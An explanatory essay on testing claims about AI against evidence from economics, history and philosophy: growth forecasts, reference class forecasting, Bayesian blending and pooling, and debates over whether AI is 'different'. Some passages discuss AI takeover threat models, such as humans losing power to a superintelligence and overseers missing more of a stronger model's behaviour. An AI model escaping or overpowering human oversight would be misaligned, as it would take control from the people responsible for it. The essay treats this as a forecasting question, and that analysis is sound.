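# Testing Claims about AI with Evidence from Economics, History and Other Fields

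## What it means to test a claim about AI with evidence from other fields

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often use evidence from other fields. A researcher estimating how quickly offices will adopt AI can look at how long factories took to switch from steam to electricity. To test a claim that AI will make the economy grow ten times faster, the researcher can check whether any economy's growth has ever sped up that much. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such comparisons, most visibly in forecasts of economic growth.

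In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve of them AI adds less than 3 percentage points a year to growth, and in nine of those it adds no more than 1.3 points. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by no more than 0.71% over a decade, or about 0.07 points a year. The other two forecasts are much higher. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy in which machines take over all work within 20 years and growth reaches 18% a year. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, gives growth of 30% a year by 2035 on its default settings.

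AI insiders tend to give growth figures at the high end. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites figures of 10 to 15% a year from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and 30% or more from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

The two camps overlap more than this makes it sound. Korinek is an economist, and Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists and 52 people from AI companies and AI policy. The median forecast in both groups was growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030. The very high growth figures come from particular models and some prominent insiders.

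### What the growth figures mean

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate lead to large differences in output over a decade or two. If output multiplies by M over T years, the yearly growth rate is M^(1/T) − 1. Output that doubles in 15 years grows by 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7% a year, and output that rises tenfold in 15 years grows 16.6% a year. If two economies start at the same size and grow at these rates, the second ends up five times as large, although its growth rate is only about three and a half times as high.

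| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 7% | 10 | 2.8 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the economist Chad Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, so the top row is about normal for a rich country. The investment manager ARK Invest thinks 7% is plausible. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that the economy would double every decade at that rate. Even one extra percentage point makes a large difference over time. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, compares growth of 2.5% and 3.5% a year. The US economy would reach $43.7 trillion in 2050 at the lower rate and $54.7 trillion at the higher.

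Writers on AI use the term *explosive growth* for economic growth about ten times as fast as today's. The threshold varies a little, but Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, sets it at more than 30% a year for world output.

A technology can also raise output once without changing the growth rate. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek worked through both one-off gains and faster growth in a 2023 paper that Cunningham summarises. Suppose AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive, and cognitive work is 60% of the economy. Output then rises once, by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. If AI also speeds up invention, growth itself might go from 1.5% to 2.5% a year. Over 20 years, the old rate alone adds about a third to output, while the one-off gain and the faster rate together nearly double it.

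### Two bodies of evidence

*Adjacent-field evidence* means data or findings from outside AI that are used to judge a claim about AI. For example, an economist might cite the decades that factories took to electrify as evidence against a forecast of rapid AI adoption. *AI-specific evidence* means measurements of AI itself, such as scores on standard tests (benchmarks), the amount of computation used to train a model, prices and revenue. One example, which the computer scientist Boaz Barak discusses in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, is the length of programming task that the leading models at a given date can complete with a 50% success rate. This length is measured by how long the task takes a human, and it has doubled at regular intervals.

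Economists who forecast low growth rely mostly on the history of things other than AI, whereas optimists start from AI's recent record. In Karger and colleagues' survey, these economists cited historical base rates, slow adoption and the economic effects of earlier technologies. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, illustrates the difference with a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who fitted their growth model to more than 40 years of data. Optimists see the past three to five years of AI progress as reason to doubt that the model's basic parameters will hold.

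Some work combines AI-specific evidence with evidence from other fields. Acemoglu's estimate begins with AI-specific evidence, a study of which job tasks AI could affect. GATE runs its projections of computing power through a theory of growth that economists already used, and *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) presents it as a bridge between economists and AI practitioners. Evidence from other fields can also favour fast growth, as in Davidson's case for explosive growth, which draws on 10,000 years in which growth rates rose.

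How much the choice of evidence matters depends on what the camps disagree about. Cunningham has argued that they mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking respondents to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert 5.3%. The long-run forecasts varied mostly because respondents disagreed about how capable AI affects an economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress. If that is right, better benchmarks would leave much of the dispute unresolved, because a benchmark score doesn't show how an economy responds to very capable AI.

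The survey is weak evidence on this point, though. About one in forty of the experts the team invited ended up in the final sample. The team also capped growth at 10% a year in its pooled estimates, so a respondent who expected 30% counted the same as one who expected 10%.

### The outside view

The *outside view*, an idea from psychology, means forecasting from what happened in similar cases instead of from the details of the present one. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Their example was one of Kahneman's own projects.

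In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, each member wrote down how long the remaining work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish, and rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later, according to the original passage, which the web post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints. The expert's own guess had been between 18 and 30 months too, and the better forecast came out only when Kahneman asked about other teams.

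Kahneman applied the technical terms to this story in a later account in McKinsey Quarterly. A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to predict it, which here meant the other curriculum teams. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within that class, and the base rate of giving up was 40%. The outside view was the resulting forecast that the team had a large chance of failing and would otherwise take seven to ten years to finish. Kahneman conceded that the expert's informal survey fell short of scientific standards.

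In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure called *reference class forecasting* and applied it to the costs of large transport projects. As *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes it, the forecaster picks a class of finished projects, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution, without trying to predict its particular problems. Planners in Britain, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland have since used the method, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016).

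Flyvbjerg had a second reason for ignoring the details of a plan, which was that the planners may be deliberately distorting the numbers. Planners told interviewers that they knew budgets were too low and kept quiet because an honest figure would have lost them the funding. A forecast based on finished projects avoids both this distortion and sincere optimism. The same concern applies to AI, since some of the highest growth forecasts come from people with a stake in AI companies.

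The hard step is picking the class of earlier cases, which has to be large enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Planners can usually find such a class for roads and railways, but it is much less obvious what the earlier cases are for AI.

### Five kinds of claim about AI

Which earlier cases are relevant depends on the claim, and forecasts of AI often combine several claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, separates the arrival of a technical capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society. Forecasts for these can be decades apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the study, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

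Claims about AI can concern its capability, adoption or economic effects. Two further claims, that progress will come in a sudden jump and that people will lose control of the resulting AI, need their own evidence. Forecasters have looked to other fields for evidence on all five.

| Kind of claim | Example | An outside field used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| When a capability arrives | AI will match human experts by a given year | Neuroscience: estimates of how much computation a human brain performs |
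| Whether progress jumps | One new system will leap many years ahead of the trend | History of technology: how often earlier technologies made such leaps |
| How fast AI is adopted | Most firms will hand routine office work to AI within five years | Economic history: the spread of electricity and computers |
| How much the economy grows | Output will grow 30% a year | Macroeconomics: growth records going back centuries |
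| Whether AI can be controlled | Advanced AI could take power from people | History of conquest: small expeditions that overthrew large states |

Evidence that is useful for one row may be useless for another. The slow spread of electricity bears on how soon firms will reorganise around AI, but not on how soon AI will be able to do the work. Growth is harder to assess because it depends on other rows. Karger and colleagues describe growth forecasts as joint forecasts of capability and of diffusion, the spread of a technology into common use, so two people can agree on a growth figure for incompatible reasons. Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasting draws on too narrow a set of disciplines, and recommend bringing in econometricians and historians of technology.

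### General-purpose technologies

To study AI's adoption and its effect on growth, economists usually compare it with other *general-purpose technologies*, which most of the economy uses, which keep improving and which prompt further inventions. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, counts AI among them, along with the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the Internet. According to Zeytoon-Nejad, the largest gains from electricity appeared outside the electricity industry, in the industries that used it. Such gains take time. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920 (Inference Magazine, *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*).

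Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose forecast is one of the fourteen in Cunningham's collection, based their estimates directly on earlier technologies. They calculated that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points if its gains matched those of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if they matched those of digital technology in the US in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The choice of precedent alone changes the estimate by half a point a year, and both estimates are well within the range of the economists' low forecasts.

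General-purpose technologies have mostly produced one-off gains. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that industrialisation, electrification and computerisation each raised living standards greatly, after which growth settled down again. None of these technologies ever produced growth of 18% or 30% a year, so forecasters cannot base such rates on this class. Anyone who expects those rates has to argue that AI belongs in a different class, usually because it could itself do the research behind further inventions.

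Sceptics challenge comparisons that favour fast growth in the same way. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy granted that growth has accelerated in the past and has sometimes reached double digits. But Clancy said these episodes are weak guides to what AI would do, because economists do not usually attribute any of them to a sudden influx of intelligence. Clancy still thought they were a good reason to give another acceleration some chance.

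## Why evidence from other fields counts and how to weigh it

Clancy called earlier accelerations weak evidence about AI, but weak evidence should still move a forecast a little. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the general reason in 1947 with the *requirement of total evidence*: anyone who assigns a probability should use all the relevant information they have. Carnap regarded this as part of the methodology of induction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. It is a rule for applying probability theory and does not follow from the theory itself. For example, a forecaster can correctly calculate one probability of rapid AI adoption from AI sales figures alone, and another from those figures plus the history of electricity. Probability theory doesn't determine which one to act on. Under Carnap's requirement, the forecaster should act on the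 one that uses both kinds of data.

*The principle of total evidence reprised* (Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) describes a murder trial in Venice in which the court ignored evidence already in its file and sentenced the suspect to life in prison. The court relied on one forensic result, a match between the victim's DNA and traces on a necklace from the suspect's flat. An earlier laboratory had found no DNA on the necklace, and nobody could rule out contamination. Investigators had also found a fingermark in the victim's blood that matched neither the suspect nor the victim, shoe marks that matched none of the suspect's shoes, and household items with no trace of the victim's blood.

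The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision maker always prefers to collect free evidence instead of ignoring it. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Suppose an official must decide whether to fund a retraining programme before AI reaches offices. The programme is worth +10 if adoption is fast and −10 if it is slow, and waiting is worth 0. The official thinks fast and slow adoption are equally likely, so both options have an expected value of 0. The official can first read a free study of past technologies, which is equally likely to leave the probability of fast adoption at 70% or at 30%. At 70%, the programme is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the official funds it. At 30%, the official waits and gets 0. Reading the study first therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 4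 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, compared with 0 for deciding without it.

Schwarz objects in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is false as a general claim, and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. For evidence about AI, the main worry is that people will misread it. The official's expected gain of 2 depends on the official's own probabilities, and reading about the history of electricity can worsen the forecast of someone who overestimates how informative it is. Good's result is a reason to look at the evidence, but it doesn't show how much weight to give it.

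### When evidence is relevant

Under the usual definition in probability theory, evidence supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. This definition applies to evidence from any field. Carnap's requirement covers only relevant evidence, so a critic can accept it and still say that steam engines are irrelevant to AI, but the difference in field is not enough to show this.

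Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to the hypothesis that the need to reorganise work is what generally delays new technologies. Electricity took about four decades to overtake steam. Say a delay that long had an 80% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, so the forecaster's probability rises from 50% to 67%. If AI also requires firms to reorganise, the forecaster should now expect slower adoption of AI, even though the evidence was only about factories. Carnap thought links like this were common. In a 1950 remark quoted by Taroni and colleagues, he said that cases of strict irrelevance are "much more rare than is usually assumed".

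The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes a technical problem with treating an analogy as new evidence. The facts behind an analogy are usually already known, so in Bayesian terms they are part of the background knowledge, and mentioning them can't raise a probability again. Most economists, for example, already knew that electrification was slow. History therefore belongs in the starting probability, before the forecaster adds AI's own measurements. That starting probability is incomplete if the forecaster has never looked at the history, but a forecaster who has already allowed for it shouldn't count it twice.

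### How far a reference class should move a forecast

Suppose a reference class of past technologies gives a 5% chance of some outcome. A forecaster who thinks the class is irrelevant to AI says 40%. Let w be the probability that the class does apply. The blended forecast is then

w × 5% + (1 − w) × 40%.

This gives 8.5% if w is 0.9, 22.5% if w is 0.5 and 36.5% if w is 0.1. Ignoring the class, or claiming that AI falls outside every class, means setting w to zero. Doubts about a comparison justify lowering w, but only certainty that the class is irrelevant justifies setting it to zero. Forecasters can also use the formula to work out the w their forecast implies. A forecaster who settles on 39% has set w at about 0.03, and can ask whether it is reasonable to be 97% sure that the class is irrelevant.

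Small weights matter most when the forecaster's own estimate is close to zero. If a sceptic gives an outcome a 1% chance and the reference class implies 40%, a w of 0.1 raises the forecast to 4.9%, nearly five times as high. Clancy is in roughly this situation with past accelerations in growth.

The 40% in the first example has to be a forecast based on all the evidence except the reference class. If the forecaster has already lowered it because of history, blending counts the history twice.

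### Partial pooling

Many forecasts concern a quantity instead of a yes-or-no outcome, and for these statisticians have a method called *partial pooling*. The estimate for AI is an average of AI's own data and the mean of other technologies, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance):

estimate = (a × AI's own average + b × mean of other technologies) / (a + b), where a = n/σ² and b = 1/τ².

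Here n is the number of measurements of AI, σ is the typical error in one measurement, and τ is how much technologies truly differ from each other, expressed as a standard deviation.

This example uses invented numbers for the yearly rise in the share of office work done with a new technology. Past technologies averaged 2 percentage points a year, measurements of AI so far average 8, and σ is 4 points. With one measurement of AI and a τ of 2, a is 1/16 and b is 1/4, so other technologies get 80% of the weight and the estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 points a year. The table shows how the weight and the estimate change as AI data accumulate and as technologies differ more from one another. Each cell gives the weight on other technologies, then the estimate.

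| Measurements of AI | Technologies much alike (τ = 1) | Moderately different (τ = 2) | Very different (τ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94%, 2.4 points | 80%, 3.2 points | 50%, 5.0 points |
| 4 | 80%, 3.2 points | 50%, 5.0 points | 20%, 6.8 points |
| 16 | 50%, 5.0 points | 20%, 6.8 points | 6%, 7.6 points |

The borrowed part shrinks down each column and along each row, but it never quite reaches zero.

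Only measurements of the quantity being estimated count towards n. A hundred new benchmark scores would improve an estimate of how fast benchmark scores rise, but would not change the estimate in the table. So it can make sense to rely heavily on history when estimating AI's effect on economic growth, because there is little data on that effect, and hardly at all when estimating the trend in benchmark scores.

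The table also simplifies the problem. It treats τ as known, but nobody can estimate τ well from the half a dozen or so general-purpose technologies on record. Someone who suspects that AI is quite unlike earlier technologies is in effect choosing a large τ. Measurements of AI may also share errors, for instance if they all come from one survey, and sixteen such measurements give less information than sixteen independent ones.

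### What lets a finding carry over

Both methods leave a number to judgement, w in blending and τ in pooling. Counting similarities is an unreliable way to choose it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill reasoned that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, the chance that they share any further property is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this fails. There is no agreed way to count properties, and the people who list them are rarely neutral, stressing similarities or differences depending on whether they favour the comparison. Many similarities are also irrelevant.

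In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a better approach, which was to lay out an analogy as a table with a column for each case. *Horizontal relations* are similarities between the columns, such as electricity and AI both having uses in most industries and both improving after their introduction. *Vertical relations* are connections within a column, such as the one between having to rearrange factories around electric motors and the long wait for higher productivity. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, so a comparison between electricity and AI needs a *shared mechanism*, a cause at work in both the past case and AI.

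Paul Bartha's 2010 account also begins with the vertical relations. The person making the argument must clearly state the connection in the known case, and there must be reason to think it could also hold in the new one. A *disanalogy*, a difference said to stop a conclusion from carrying over, is critical only if it affects that connection. For example, AI reaches its users over an internet that already exists, whereas electricity needed new power lines. This difference undermines the comparison if building power lines delayed electrification, but it hardly matters if the delay came from rearranging factories. A critic who only points out that AI is software hasn't said which caused the delay.

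A difference can even strengthen a conclusion. One of the encyclopedia's examples is that microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest Mars might once have had life. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold is bad for life. Similarly, if AI can help firms reorganise, it is less like electricity, but in a way that suggests faster adoption. The delay in adopting electricity would then be a sensible upper estimate for AI.

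Hesse's causal requirement may be too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and in 1749 he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted electricity. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. The encyclopedia still treats his reasoning as a good argument, because a strong correlation can make a conclusion plausible. But Franklin could call for an experiment to test his prediction, which a forecaster writing about the economy of 2040 can't do.

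Some analogies don't yield a probability. Bartha's defence of analogical reasoning covers only arguments that a hypothesis is plausible enough to deserve investigation. A single historical case can often meet that standard, but it can't supply a figure like the 5% in the blending example. A forecaster needs a set of cases to estimate such a figure, and it matters how those cases were chosen.

Researchers must not pick cases for their outcome. Kahneman's curriculum expert remembered the teams that had given up as well as those that had finished. If the expert had looked only at published textbooks, the base rate of failure would have seemed to be zero. Lists of general-purpose technologies carry a similar risk because they include only technologies that transformed the economy. They can show how long a transformation takes, but not how often a promising technology causes one. A study of past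 technological jumps can serve as a baseline only if the researchers also counted the technologies that never jumped.

The measures being compared also have to match. Electricity took four decades to overtake steam in its share of horsepower. The closest equivalent for AI would be its share of the work done, so comparing those four decades with the time it takes for half of all firms to use AI in any form would be misleading.

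### Armstrong's test for trends

Some forecasts extend a trend without naming any cause, so there is no mechanism to check. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a test for such forecasts in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012). The forecaster imagines an alternative history that still fits what we know about geology, biology and economics. If either the trend or the real outcome could easily change without the other, the model probably doesn't work.

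Armstrong applied this to a growth model by the economist Robin Hanson, which treats the rise of human brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of accelerations. The model extrapolates from the gaps between them and the growth rates that followed. It predicts another acceleration about three centuries after the Industrial Revolution, after which the economy would double every one to two weeks. Hanson argued that only minds that can be copied, either AI or computer emulations of human brains, could plausibly cause this.

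Armstrong tested Hanson's model against imagined histories and concluded that it fails in both directions. To change the trend, Armstrong imagined a climate that kept people hunting for much longer, or crops so nutritious that farming began far sooner. Either would change the dates fed into the model, and so its prediction, but copying a brain would be just as hard. To change the outcome, Armstrong imagined that humans had descended from a hibernating species and had brains that were easy to preserve and slice for scanning. Brain emulations might then have arrived in the 1960s or 1970s, even though the economic history, and so the model's prediction, would be the same.

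*Moore's law*, the regular doubling of measures of computing power, did much better. Armstrong imagined that Intel had gone bankrupt early, or that nobody had discovered photolithography (the use of light to print circuits on chips), and didn't think either would clearly have broken the trend. It had continued through several changes in technology and in what people used computers for.

Readers raised good objections in the comments. One asked who decides whether an imagined history is plausible. For example, Armstrong had suggested that ancient Greece could have industrialised, and other readers replied that steam engines needed cheap coal and better iron than anyone had then. Moving the Industrial Revolution back two thousand years also might not matter much, since it would only cut the gap after the start of farming from about 12,000 years to 10,000. Another reader thought the test only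 reflected differences in sample size, as Hanson had about four data points and Moore's law about 25.

Another complaint was that Armstrong had tested Moore's law too leniently. Armstrong answered that a global communist takeover might have broken it, because communist states seem not to have had a Moore's law of their own, so perhaps the law needs the condition "in a market economy". Exchanges like this are probably the test's main benefit, because they reveal unstated conditions. Armstrong admitted that the test was informal and subjective, so failing it is a reason to give a trend less weight but doesn't justify ignoring the trend.

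### Rival reference classes

AI belongs to many classes at once, and the probability we assign to an outcome depends on which class we use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It is best known as a problem for defining probability as frequency, and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that most other accounts of probability face a version of it too. His solution was to treat every probability as conditional. Rapid growth would then have one probability given that AI is a general-purpose technology and another given that it is an invention that can do research, and neither would be the one true probability. Hájek conceded that this leaves the practical problem of deciding which probability to act on.

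Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone making a great many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its predictions hold up in one group after another, but AI's effect on the world economy will happen only once, so predictions about it can't be checked that way.

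Narrowing the class doesn't solve this problem, because the class closest to AI is technologies that can carry out research by themselves, and none existed before AI.

Forecasters can still use several classes together. Suppose three classes give an outcome chances of 1%, 10% and 40%, and a forecaster weights them at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 11.5%. A second forecaster who swaps the largest and smallest weights gets 23.2%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of about two, while the highest and lowest class estimates differ by a factor of forty. The forecasters now disagree only about the weights, which they can debate by asking which class shares a mechanism with AI.

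### The dispute over the term "outside view"

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argued that people should stop using the term, which originally meant reference class forecasting, as in Kahneman's story. From memories of hundreds of conversations, Kokotajlo listed eight things that people called the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to expert surveys, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known forecast of when advanced AI will arrive appeared both on this list and on a list of things people called the *inside view*, which originally meant forecasting from the details of the case. Kokotajlo had the impression that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

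Kokotajlo's main worry was that someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" gains credibility from the good record of reference class forecasting, even when the claim comes from a hunch. Kokotajlo also objected to the common practice of averaging outside-view and inside-view estimates with intuitive weights. In Kokotajlo's reading, the research on forecasting tournaments doesn't support it. The blending formula can be misused in the same way. It has a clear meaning only if w is the probability of something definite, such as that a named cause of delay also applies to AI.

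Kokotajlo did not object to reference classes, but recommended saying "reference class", "trend extrapolation", "deference" or "intuition", whichever was accurate. In this vocabulary, a reference class needs more cases and a closer fit than an analogy does. By that standard, a comparison with one historical conquest is an analogy, and the short list of general-purpose technologies falls between the two.

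At the start of the post, Kokotajlo disagrees with someone who had said that because nobody has seen a takeoff of artificial general intelligence (a rapid rise in the abilities of AI that can do most of what people can), any attempt to understand one must use the outside view and reason from past cases. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to study. Both points fit the pooling table, which gives other technologies the most weight when AI's own data are scarce, but only if those technologies are much alike.

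A later review on the forum LessWrong called the post reasonable but too absolute. The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and those concepts are still useful. The reviewer also thought the slogan had tended to make conversations worse, and preferred that people stop to ask each other what they mean by the term. Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but stood by the original, and noted that other people had found the slogan helpful. Both had only anecdotes about the slogan's effect.

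Another commenter kept using both terms for a different reason. The outside list is mostly about looking for patterns and the inside list is mostly about mechanisms, and the commenter found it helpful to track which kind of argument someone was making. But the commenter accepted part of Kokotajlo's complaint, agreeing that calling Hanson's series of accelerations an "outside view" had made the reasoning behind it sound stronger than it was.

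## Refusing evidence because it is not about AI

People sometimes dismiss an argument about AI because its numbers come from another field, before asking whether the cause behind those numbers also operates in AI. Kahneman's curriculum team could have made the same mistake by ignoring the other teams because they had been writing different courses. The courses did differ, but that was no reason to think Kahneman's team would be faster. Ignoring the other teams would have meant giving them a weight of zero in the blending formula.

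Someone who makes a reasoned disanalogy names a cause that differs between the cases and says what we should observe if the difference matters. Suppose the other teams had spent most of those years waiting for officials to approve their drafts, and officials had promised Kahneman's team a quick decision. The team could then have expected to finish sooner, and could have predicted, for example, that officials would approve the first chapters within a few months. If that approval hadn't come, the team would have had to go back to the other teams' record.

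### The essay "But AI is Different"

In *But AI is Different*, the pseudonymous writer AgentMa (2026) accuses people who fear an AI catastrophe of refusing historical evidence. According to AgentMa, when these people are given a historical reason to think the risk is overstated, they answer that AI is different in kind, so the precedent doesn't apply. AgentMa gives three examples, and the complaint fits some of them better than others.

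One argument is that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so perhaps we can control AI. The usual reply is that enslaved people had broadly human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would be both more powerful and more alien. AgentMa treats this reply as an evasion, but it rests on the causal claim that slaveholders kept control because they had more power than the people they coerced. It also implies that overseers should miss more of a model's behaviour the further its abilities exceed their own. Researchers can already test this on a small scale by having a weak model supervise a stronger one.

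AgentMa's complaint is fairer when it is about optimisation. Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly maximise one goal, so it is reasonable to ask why AI would. The answer AgentMa describes is that a sufficiently intelligent system will find things to optimise, and workarounds we can't foresee. It is hard to imagine any observation that would count against this claim, because it doesn't specify what the workarounds would be.

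The remaining example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. AgentMa wrote in May 2026 that current systems showed none of it, that no company was firing its programmers to buy more computing power, and that the real limits were the construction of data centres and algorithmic progress that itself needs computing power. The reply was that a system one step above us would get around those limits. AgentMa's evidence was about AI itself, so it could go out of date quickly. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that there was a lot of evidence that AI was already dramatically speeding up progress at the frontier. Patel cited an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, which had spent three months inside Anthropic. This doesn't show that a more capable system could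 get around every limit. But observations clearly can count for or against part of the premise, although AgentMa had said that no observation could affect it.

AgentMa says that three moves protect the premise from evidence:

- **Reference-class escape:** superintelligence lies outside any sample of past cases.
- **Capability as universal solvent:** enough intelligence removes any bottleneck.
- **Disanalogy on demand:** the future system is so loosely described that it can differ in whatever way the argument needs.

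This is a useful list of moves to watch for, because people can use each one in place of a reason. For example, someone who says that enough intelligence would end a shortage of memory chips hasn't predicted anything, but someone who says that AI will design systems that need less memory has made a forecast we can check by looking at how much memory new systems use.

AgentMa also thinks the premise explains why well-informed people put the risk as low as 1% or as high as 50%. A debate that Patel hosted in November 2026 gives this some support. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, and they agreed that the difference was not huge. They also disagreed about how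 well future AIs would treat us, and about how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. This second dispute is partly about whether evidence from existing systems applies to much more capable ones.

AgentMa quotes an earlier remark of Patel's about the Russian Revolution to show how badly abstract debate can predict the world. The revolutionary factions argued over questions such as "the working class" versus "the people". Patel thought none of them anticipated the things we now know matter far more for economic development, such as dispersed knowledge, voluntary exchange and entrepreneurs. He suspected that debates about AI might also be asking the wrong questions, and wondered how much anyone should change their mind because of the latest compelling story.

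This is a good reason to be humble, but it is one historical case. AgentMa says arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record but doesn't count how often they failed. Patel has since come to expect much faster progress. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. One reason was AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked. Patel still had to argue that this progress would carry over to AI research, so even a forecast based on AI's own record needed an argument about causes.

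AgentMa's last argument is that we still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to GDP, even with full archives, so predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone should be harder still. Under the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*, a commenter that introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent replied that putting AI in the same class as coerced populations is as uncertain as taking it out. The commenter is right, because if historians can't agree on why coerced populations stayed under control, we can't be confident that the same cause would keep AI under control. The commenter concluded that we should be very uncertain and therefore cautious, because the stakes are lopsided. How much caution is worthwhile also depends on what we would give up for it.

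Some people who worry about AI also argue from history. *Precedents for the unprecedented* compares superintelligence with humanity's dominance over physically stronger animals and with the British colonisation of Australia. The dispute is therefore often about which precedents apply, and AgentMa's contrast between empirical sceptics and philosophical worriers is too simple.

Another reader, Vivek S, told AgentMa that the history of technology is a pretty good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it will automate all human cognitive work. Electricity, television, the internet and phones didn't, but it would be dubious to conclude from this that AI won't, because there is a much clearer mechanism by which AI could.

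Vivek S is right that televisions' failure to automate office work tells us almost nothing about AI, because nobody built televisions to do that work and AI already does some of it. The reply is less convincing when it says there is no good alternative to conceptual thinking for judging the chance that humans lose power to AI. Experiments on current models and histories of conquest both provide evidence on that question, even if it is weak.

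### Refusing arguments without historical data

The opposite mistake is to reject an argument because nothing like its conclusion has happened before. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, accuses many economists of this. Byrnes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that could do what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running a company. Byrnes stresses that AGI did not exist yet.

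Byrnes blames four habits that economics courses teach. Students learn to divide inputs into labour and capital, so they class AGI as capital, like injection-moulding machines, although in many ways it would be more like labour. They learn to measure change by GDP growth, although a cheap new technology can transform the world while adding little to GDP. They learn about trade that benefits both sides, and stop asking whether a stronger party might take what it wants instead of trading. They learn to expect markets to settle at an equilibrium, where supply matches demand at a stable price.

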